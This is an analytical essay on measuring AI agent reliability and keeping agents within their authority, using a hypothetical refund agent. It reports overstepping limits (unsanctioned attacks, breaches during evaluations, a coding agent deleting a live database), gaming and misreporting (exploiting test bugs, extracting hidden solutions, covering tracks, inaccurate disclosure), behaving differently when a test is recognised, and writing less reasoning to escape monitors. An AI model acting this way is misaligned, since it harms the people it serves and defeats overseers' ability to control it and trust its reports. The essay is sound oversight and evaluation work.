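For agent A, each task contributes (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, so its score is 0.64. For agent B, the nine completed tasks each contribute (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 and the failed task contributes (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so its score is 1. A task that an agent completes half the time contributes 0. The measure gives the same score for always failing a task as for always completing it, so it is useful only alongside the success rate.

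The difference is larger when an agent has to complete the same task repeatedly. Given five attempts at a task, agent A has only a 59% chance of succeeding every time, but a nearly 100% chance of succeeding at least once. For agent B, both chances are 90%. A developer who reports the best of several attempts would make agent A look nearly perfect.

Agent B is usually easier to manage. Once the shop discovers that Agent B always fails on gift cards, it can send those requests to a clerk. Agent A might refund one customer and refuse another with an identical claim.

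Repetition could reduce agent A's errors but not agent B's. If agent A proposed each decision three times and the shop took the majority answer, the success rate would rise from 90% to 97%, provided the errors were independent and each decision was a yes or no. The shop would have to hold each refund until after the vote, because a vote can't stop a refund that has already been paid.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

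Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University compared aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They identified four dimensions of reliability that recur across these fields and devised twelve metrics to measure them in AI agents.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
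| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword their requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

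They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. In tau-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers and changes records in a database. The researchers used the 26 airline tasks that an earlier team had found free of errors.

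Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers rewrote each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and injected faults into 20% of tool calls. In other runs, they changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read records of the agents' actions and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

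Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and very small on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most handled failed tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded the request.

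Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But their confidence scores weren't always better at separating the tasks they failed from the ones they completed. On GAIA this separation barely improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On tau-bench it improved in recent models, but for most of them, setting aside the answers with the lowest confidence still worked no better than setting aside answers at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better. This is a problem for a shop that wants its agent to pay clear claims and pass doubtful ones to a clerk, because it would need reliable confidence scores to sort them.

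The newer models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on tau-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. An agent that exposed customers' data in 1% of tasks, always at the maximum severity, would still score 0.99, even though it would leak data 100 times as often as the clerks.

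The study has too few trials to measure failures that rare. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, so an agent with no violations in the study could still have a true violation rate as high as about 2.3%. If runs of the same task tend to fail together, that rate could be as high as 11%. Using only five runs also makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. Agent A, whose true score is 0.64, would score 0.71 on average.

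Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. An AI judge can make mistakes. They turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, which may have made the agents more consistent than they would be in normal use. They also didn't test the agents against attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds that researchers should test whether an agent that acts on other systems can recover from errors and remain under control.

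Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can foresee their failures, so reliability is worth measuring separately. One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, since it would be perfectly consistent and could always be fully confident. They reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

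Their reply is convincing for agents at today's accuracy, but the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with an average success rate of *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 90% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1, while at 99% it must be at least 0.96. We can infer much less about serious errors from high accuracy. A refund agent that gets 99.9% of requests right could still leak data in the remaining 0.1%, ten times as often as the clerks do.

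### Longer tasks and higher success rates

The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of mostly software tasks, usually by timing them. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

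METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, as the commentator Ramez Naam reads the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut that length by about three quarters. The drop was steeper for Claude Opus 4.5 on an older set of tasks, from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

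An 80% success rate is still a low standard for an agent that pays out money. A curve of METR's type that shows 50% success on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 4-hour tasks would reach 99% at about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the ten-minute figure. In its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so the curve is least informative in that range.

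Even the published figures are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The journalist Timothy Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also come from errors in the human times. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tentatively estimates that correcting them could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Mythos Preview, this would give a 50% horizon of roughly 11 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 5 hours. METR considers both adjustments very uncertain.

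An agent may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore resembled agent B on most tasks and agent A on the others. An organisation that knew in advance which tasks the agent would always complete could use it for much longer tasks than its 80% horizon suggests.

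Time horizons also don't transfer easily to other kinds of work. METR's note on the limits of time horizons (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent had to use a computer visually than for software tasks. A refund agent that reads the shop's screens could therefore do much worse than one that gets the same data through software, even with the same model.

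Agents appear less reliable in workplace data than in METR's chart. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam estimates that agents achieved 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These numbers aren't directly comparable with METR's, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might finish the same work much faster. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold, but projections from METR's chart are more than thirty times the workplace figures. Messier tasks probably explain part of the remaining gap.

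METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A shop whose refund policy requires clerks to use discretion should be cautious about relying on an agent's coding results.

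### When the tests themselves are wrong

A benchmark can contain wrong answers or unclear instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors of this kind in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. If all these errors caused correct work to be rejected, a perfect agent would score 52%. When they removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose considerably. The agents' confidence also looked better calibrated, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

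Errors in a test matter more as agents improve. If 1% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, the score is still roughly right for an agent that fails 20% of tasks, but for an agent that fails 0.5%, most of the apparent failures will come from mistakes in the key.

The shop would face this problem if it graded its agent against the clerks' past decisions. If the clerks' ordinary errors (3% of requests) and the agent's (2%) are independent, the two will disagree on almost 5% of requests, and the agent will seem worse than the clerks although it is better. An agent that made all the same decisions as the clerks, including their mistakes, would get a perfect score. The shop could have an experienced reviewer decide each disagreement, about 50 for each day's requests. She should also check a sample of cases where the agent and the clerks agree, since both may have misread the same rule.

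Some agents exploit faults in a test. The Decoder reports that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted these attempts, and didn't consider either figure reliable. A refund agent could similarly pass every test without applying the policy if it found last month's decisions in the order database. The shop should therefore keep the correct decisions where the agent can't read them and have someone examine how it reached its answers. It needs separate tests for whether the agent will exceed its instructions in real work.

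## Can tests show that an agent will stay within its authority?

The refund agent can do its job badly, for example by paying $45 on a $40 claim. It can also do something the shop never permitted, such as opening the staff payroll file to check whether a claimant works there, or splitting a $350 claim into two payments to get around its $200 limit per payment. Most reliability tests measure how well an agent does permitted work. Even the most common rule violation on the Princeton study's airline tasks, a wrong charge or refund, was closer to bad work than to exceeding authority.

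### Why a skill test can miss the problem

Suppose the shop gives the agent 1,000 saved requests and compares its payments with the correct ones. An agent that opened the payroll file and paid the right amount would get a full score. The test might not include a payroll file, since engineers often build test environments with only what the task needs. Clerks also settled most of the saved requests by permitted means, so the agent would rarely have a reason to look for another way.

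Agents seem to overstep their authority mostly to finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one simulated task, a user asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model used a secret credential to read the company's internal messages without permission.

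Greater skill can make this more expensive. The expected daily cost of overstepping is

occasions per day × share of occasions on which the agent tries × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success.

Suppose a prohibited shortcut would help with ten of the shop's requests a day, the agent tries it on 1% of them, and each successful attempt causes a leak that costs $5,000. If 2% of attempts succeed, the expected cost is $10 a day. For a more skilled agent that succeeds half the time, the expected cost is $250 a day. Even if the skilled agent tried the shortcut half as often, the expected cost would be $125 a day.

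Success rates can rise very quickly from one model to the next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked three OpenAI models to take control of a simulated company network with no human defenders. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because AISI had assigned the break-in and disabled the models' safeguards, the result measures their ability to break in rather than their inclination to do so.

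Skill can also reduce overstepping, since a more capable agent finds a permitted solution more often. But people tend to give more capable agents harder work, which creates new occasions to overstep.

### What counts as a control incident

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, as long as the operator imposed them to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The shop's agent could therefore cause a control incident by opening the payroll file even if nobody had written a rule against it.

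"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint and the agent obeys it, the agencies wouldn't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. Such an attack can still leak a customer's address, so the shop needs separate tests for fraud. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

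The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but doesn't result in one. An attempt that software blocks would often qualify. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say some practices may apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies list severity scoring as future work, so two companies could disagree about which actions are "significant".

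### Incidents on real systems

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin, an ordinary customer of Replit, reported that its commercial coding agent had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

The best-known cases of 2026 came from the work of AI developers and testers themselves. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. The Australian prime minister confirmed this in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude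 models had gained access to three organisations' systems during evaluations, after someone mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, while it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions outside the simulation, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them, says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't say how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. According to IT Brief UK, AISI also attributed the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. In October AISI published a further inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack.

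These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their authority on real systems, but they are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the agents' job in those runs was to break into computers.

### The UK institute's simulation

Overstepping is common in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried at least sometimes to reach its goal through an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

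AISI then built a simulation to study the behaviour more closely. It gave agents difficult cybersecurity challenges, told them that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to every action, so the agents couldn't reach real systems. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

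Under these conditions, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software other people depend on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran fewer tests of GPT-5.5.

Clear instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published a few weeks before AISI's own account, gives results for GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the instructions. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The 12% and the later 29.2% may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so they shouldn't be read as a trend.) A rate of 0.4% still isn't negligible, because an agent that met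 one such occasion a day would overstep about once every 250 days.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A shop that relies on its agent to ask before acting should therefore also test what the agent does when nobody gives it a proper answer.

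### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI tested the same tendency in several other ways. All the figures below come from artificial conditions.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after an access error or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
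| Made an unauthorised transaction, without a policy on when to ask | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction, with that policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag on replayed staff coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI made most of these tests deliberately difficult. The decoy test used the hardest hacking problems, some of them perhaps impossible, and the transaction tests used ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records. The test in the last row is the closest to ordinary work, because OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with software simulating the tools.

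GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every row, but much worse in AISI's simulation. The decoy test and the simulation ranked the two models in opposite orders, even though both involved difficult cybersecurity tasks with a tempting target nearby. Good behaviour in one test of authority is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. OpenAI warns that a zero in the decoy test, which used only two planted services, doesn't show that the model would respect every limit.

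The transaction tests are the most relevant to the shop. A policy telling the model when to ask for approval reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, but GPT-6 Astra's rate of disclosing data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer version of a model can be worse at staying within its authority. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

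The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A refund agent that gives up whenever a record is missing isn't much use, but one trained never to give up may look for the record in places it isn't allowed to search.

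OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer's tests can catch such a regression before release, but it doesn't show how many regressions they miss. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, when it released the next version. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

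### When a model recognises the test

AI models often notice when they are being tested, and they can behave differently when they do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's tests, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had little time to examine it.

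The shop can estimate how much test recognition weakens a clean result. If the agent meets 300 staged temptations and never attempts a prohibited action, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its rate of attempts per temptation. But if it recognised half of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 150 are informative, and the limit rises to 2%. The true limit may be higher still, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

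Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may attack a target only after correctly identifying it as fake. AISI considers this a serious limitation of its simulation, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. Such attacks are still some cause for concern, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

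More realistic tests should help. When OpenAI replayed its staff's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, a far smaller share than in Apollo's tests. But the difficulty is likely to grow, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra did.

### When written reasoning reveals too little

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A tester might hope that reading it will reveal any plan to break a rule.

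Even frank reasoning may not predict what a model will do. In a set of runs where overstepping was especially likely, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra considered the scope of its task in every run but often overstepped it anyway. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but harmless, or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out the important part. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating information, and that it could complete harder tasks without writing any reasoning. In one test, just telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. Much of this evidence is artificial because OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring in many of the tests. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning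 inside unrelated text.

On replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' reasoning to judge their behaviour, so some of the improvement could come from Astra's reasoning being less revealing rather than from better conduct.

A log of actions avoids part of the problem, but it is less useful for subtler failures, such as deliberately poor work, because the same actions could be honest mistakes.

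### Do these tests overstate or understate the risk?

One could argue that the alarming figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI removed safeguards that customers normally have, chose tasks that require hacking, and left the instructions vague in the version with the higher rates. The shop's agent would have a narrow job and clear rules. On OpenAI's replayed tasks, which resemble normal work more closely, GPT-6 Astra received a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks.

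The opposite argument is that ordinary tests are too easy, because they contain few occasions to exceed authority. Suppose a prohibited shortcut would help with one request in 500, and the agent takes it on 5% of those occasions. It would then exceed its authority once in 10,000 requests, or about every ten days at the shop. A test with 3,000 ordinary requests would contain about six such occasions, and the agent would get through it without a violation about 74% of the time. The shop would need about 30,000 ordinary requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation. If it staged the occasions itself, it would need only about 60 of them.

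Both arguments can be right, because they concern different quantities. A staged test estimates how often an agent oversteps when it has an occasion to, but not how often occasions arise in real work. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the shop's agent would overstep, and a clean run on ordinary requests gives little assurance about what it would do when an occasion arose. The real incidents make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a product of simulation. But most of them happened while powerful models were being tested or developed, so there is much less evidence about ordinary commercial use.

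Better data could narrow the disagreement. Developers could run the same staged tests with safeguards on and off to show how much the safeguards prevent. Companies could count how often their agents are refused, reach a spending limit or lack a permission in real work, and record what the agents do next. If agents in production then overstep their authority about as often as in staged tests, ordinary tests understate the risk. If they overstep far less often, and not merely because software blocks them, the staged tests exaggerate it. OpenAI monitors all tool use in its public deployment of GPT-6 Astra, so it could compare the rate of flags in real use with the rate predicted from its replayed tasks.

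### What a criterion can require

The shop has to write down what its agent may do before anyone can test whether it stays within those limits. It can then require that the agent attempt no prohibited action in tests designed to invite one. These might include a claim just above the $200 limit, or a missing record that the agent could find by opening another customer's file. Blocked attempts should count as failures, because a block that works in the test may fail later or may not stop a more skilled model. Some tests should leave out a rule that any sensible clerk would know, because an agent that obeys a clearly stated rule may still overstep when the rule is unstated. Basing the tests on real requests and keeping them secret from the vendor would make them harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

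Even a perfect score can't rule out prohibited attempts. If 300 staged occasions show that the agent's rate of such attempts is below 1%, and real work brings ten occasions a day, the agent could still make one every ten days, which is as often as the clerks make a serious error. Limits on what the agent can do might stop some of these attempts.

The agent must also recognise requests outside its field, such as a tax question or a threat of legal action, and pass them to a clerk. Hsu and colleagues include this requirement in their example criterion for a coding agent. The shop should also count how many ordinary refunds the agent passes on by mistake, because an agent that sent all 1,000 daily requests to the clerks would catch every unsuitable one without handling any refunds itself.

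The shop should also require a report of every attempted prohibited action, including those that software blocked. If software blocks 99 out of 100 attempts, a record of only the successful ones would show one incident. The reports should come from logs that the agent can't edit.

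## How far can limits on an agent replace trust in it?

An owner needs to know less about how often an agent fails when the agent can do less damage. The shop can't easily show that its refund agent will never leak data or attempt a prohibited action, but it can restrict the agent so that a failure does little damage and staff can reverse it.

### Why a smaller worst case needs less evidence

The expected daily cost of serious errors is

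requests per day × error rate × damage per error.

For the clerks this is $500 a day. If the shop accepts the same cost from the agent, the highest error rate it can allow depends on how much damage each error does. The rule of three then gives the number of requests the agent must handle without a serious error.

| Damage per serious error | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free requests needed |
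|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (a month) |
| $500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (three days) |
| $50 | 1 in 100 | 300 (about seven hours) |

The shop might reduce the damage from a leak by letting the agent see order numbers and delivery dates but not addresses or phone numbers.

Some limits also cap the loss, however often the agent makes mistakes. The shop then only has to decide whether it could bear that loss. This works only if the limit holds regardless of what the agent does. Software that blocks the agent's access to other customers' records meets this condition, but an instruction never to open them doesn't, because the agent might not follow it.

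### Limits on actions and records

The simplest limit is to leave a dangerous action out of the agent's tools. For example, a shop can give its agent a tool that only refunds existing orders to the original card, rather than a login for the payment system. A fraudster might still talk the agent into an undeserved refund, but couldn't get it to send money to a new account.

The shop can restrict the agent's access to records in a similar way. Its website identifies the customer who has logged in, so the lookup tool can return only that customer's orders. The tool has to get the customer's identity from the website rather than from the agent, because a confused or deceived agent could name the wrong customer.

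Security engineers call this approach *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The access can also be temporary. The 55 controls for agents in a draft by Hsu and colleagues include credentials that expire after a set time.

Restricting the agent to one customer's records doesn't prevent every leak. A gift order contains the recipient's address, and a thief who has taken over a customer's account can see whatever the customer could.

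### Caps on payments

The agent may pay up to $200 per request. If one fault affected all 1,000 daily requests, the agent could pay out $200,000 in a day. A daily cap of $15,000 limits that loss and still covers the usual $12,000 in payments. If requests arrived evenly and the faulty agent paid $200 on each, it would reach the cap after 75 requests, in less than two hours. Clerks would then have to handle the other 925, or those customers would have to wait.

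The daily refund cap needs to change with seasonal demand. If requests double in December, ordinary refunds come to $24,000 a day, and an agent working correctly would reach the cap at about three in the afternoon.

A cap also doesn't stop small faults. Suppose the agent overpays each of its 300 daily refunds by $9. It pays out $14,700 a day, just under the cap, and costs the shop $81,000 in 30 days. The daily cap limits how fast the shop can lose money, but the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices the fault.

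A payment cap doesn't protect customers' data. A fault that showed each customer someone else's record would cost 1,000 × $5,000, or $5 million a day, even if every refund were correct. To prevent that, the shop has to restrict the agent to the records of the customer it is serving.

### Separation, logs and undoing changes

Separation keeps an agent's work away from live systems until something else has checked it. The refund agent could put proposed payments in a queue, where a simple program compares each one with the order before passing it to the payment system. The shop can also limit the agent's internet access to a short list of approved addresses.

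A log can help people find a fault sooner, though it doesn't prevent faults by itself. If someone compares the log with the orders every evening, the $9 fault costs $2,700 instead of $81,000. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because a fault in the agent could then corrupt the log too.

Logs also help staff undo changes. Restoring last night's copy of the order database would erase today's genuine orders as well as the agent's mistakes, so the logs need enough detail for staff to reverse the agent's changes one by one. The shop could also wait a day before sending payments. Staff could then cancel a mistaken refund instead of asking the customer to return it, although honest customers would get their money a day later.

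### Ranking actions by how hard they are to reverse

Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. The examples from the shop are additions.

| Class | Example in the shop | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read or retrieve | Look up an order | Not applicable |
| 2. Analyse or compute | Work out the refund due | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write a reply for a clerk to send | Full |
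| 4. Recommend or route | Pass a claim to the fraud team | Full |
| 5. Write to internal records | Add a note to a customer's file | Reversible |
| 6. Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| 7. Communicate externally | Email a customer | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Make a bounded transaction | Place a hold on a gift card | Partial |
| 9. Move funds | Pay a refund | Irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
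| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Raise the agent's own payment limit | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| 12. Delegate or create agents | Start a second agent and give it a login | Increases other risks |

The classes are ordered only roughly by reversibility, since an email is harder to take back than a hold on a gift card. The last two come at the end because they can undo the other limits. An agent that can change permissions can remove its own cap, and one that can create agents might get around a per-agent cap.

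Under the draft, an organisation must list both the classes its agent may use and those it may not. The refund agent needs classes 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9. The shop should rule out classes 11 and 12 even if it has tested the agent thoroughly, because refunds don't require them.

An action's place in the ranking does not depend on its size. A $5 refund and a $5 million transfer both belong to class 9. An organisation can move an action down the ranking by redesigning it. For example, if the shop holds refunds for a day before paying them, a refund is closer to class 8.

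### Is reading safer than drafting a payment?

Hsu and colleagues use this ranking to argue that an autonomous read-only agent is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The read-only agent changes nothing, however long it runs unsupervised, while a user who carelessly approves the assistant's draft sends a payment that can't be reversed.

Drafting a payment for a person to approve is only class 3, and the result is fully reversible as long as she reads the draft. If she approves every draft without reading it, the assistant is in effect moving funds, which is class 9.

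Hsu and colleagues accept that the claim is weaker once an agent can read sensitive data. Their rating for reading also leaves out leaks and thefts caused by security weaknesses. Reading can itself send data out, because an agent that can open any web page may request an address that contains a customer's details.

In the shop, a read-only agent could easily be riskier than one that drafts refunds. A wrongly drafted refund costs at most $200, while a leak by the read-only agent costs $5,000. At a bank whose staff approve million-dollar transfers, it is more plausible that the drafting agent is the riskier one. An organisation therefore needs to rank its agents twice, once by what they can change and once by what they can disclose.

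### How companies restrict their agents

Many companies already use agents they don't fully trust by restricting what the agents can do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use.

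Reliability was the most common concern. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Yet the agents were in use, which Pan and colleagues call a paradox. They explain that teams restrict both where agents operate and how much they can do on their own.

Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. Short runs leave less room for errors to build up. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. It decides how to do each task but can't choose different tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so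 inside an isolated environment.

The interviews describe several other restrictions:

- A read-only agent investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports, but engineers make the changes.
- Some agents that can make changes work in an isolated copy, where rule-based checks run before anything reaches production.
- One company hides its production systems behind a simplified interface that offers the agent only certain operations.
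- Another gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it.

Many teams could also accept a delay for checks or cancellations. Of the surveyed systems whose response-time limit was reported, including those with no limit, two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond.

Limits on data seem less mature. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data, and the interviewed teams said they currently put the quality of results ahead of security. For security, they often relied on general restrictions such as read-only access, which doesn't stop leaks.

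The study is good evidence that teams commonly restrict agents, but weaker evidence that the restrictions make agents succeed. Pan and colleagues selected systems that had reached users, so they can't show whether failed projects used the same limits. Participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Sixty people answered the question about steps, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Models have improved since 2025, and some teams may have loosened their limits.

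### Giving each agent its own identity

Software can enforce an agent's permissions only if it can distinguish the agent from other users. If an agent that handles refunds logs in as the head of customer service, it can open everything she can, perhaps including the payroll file, and the log will record its actions as hers.

The US standards agency NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. What an agent may do should be kept separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be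 recorded in a log it can't alter.

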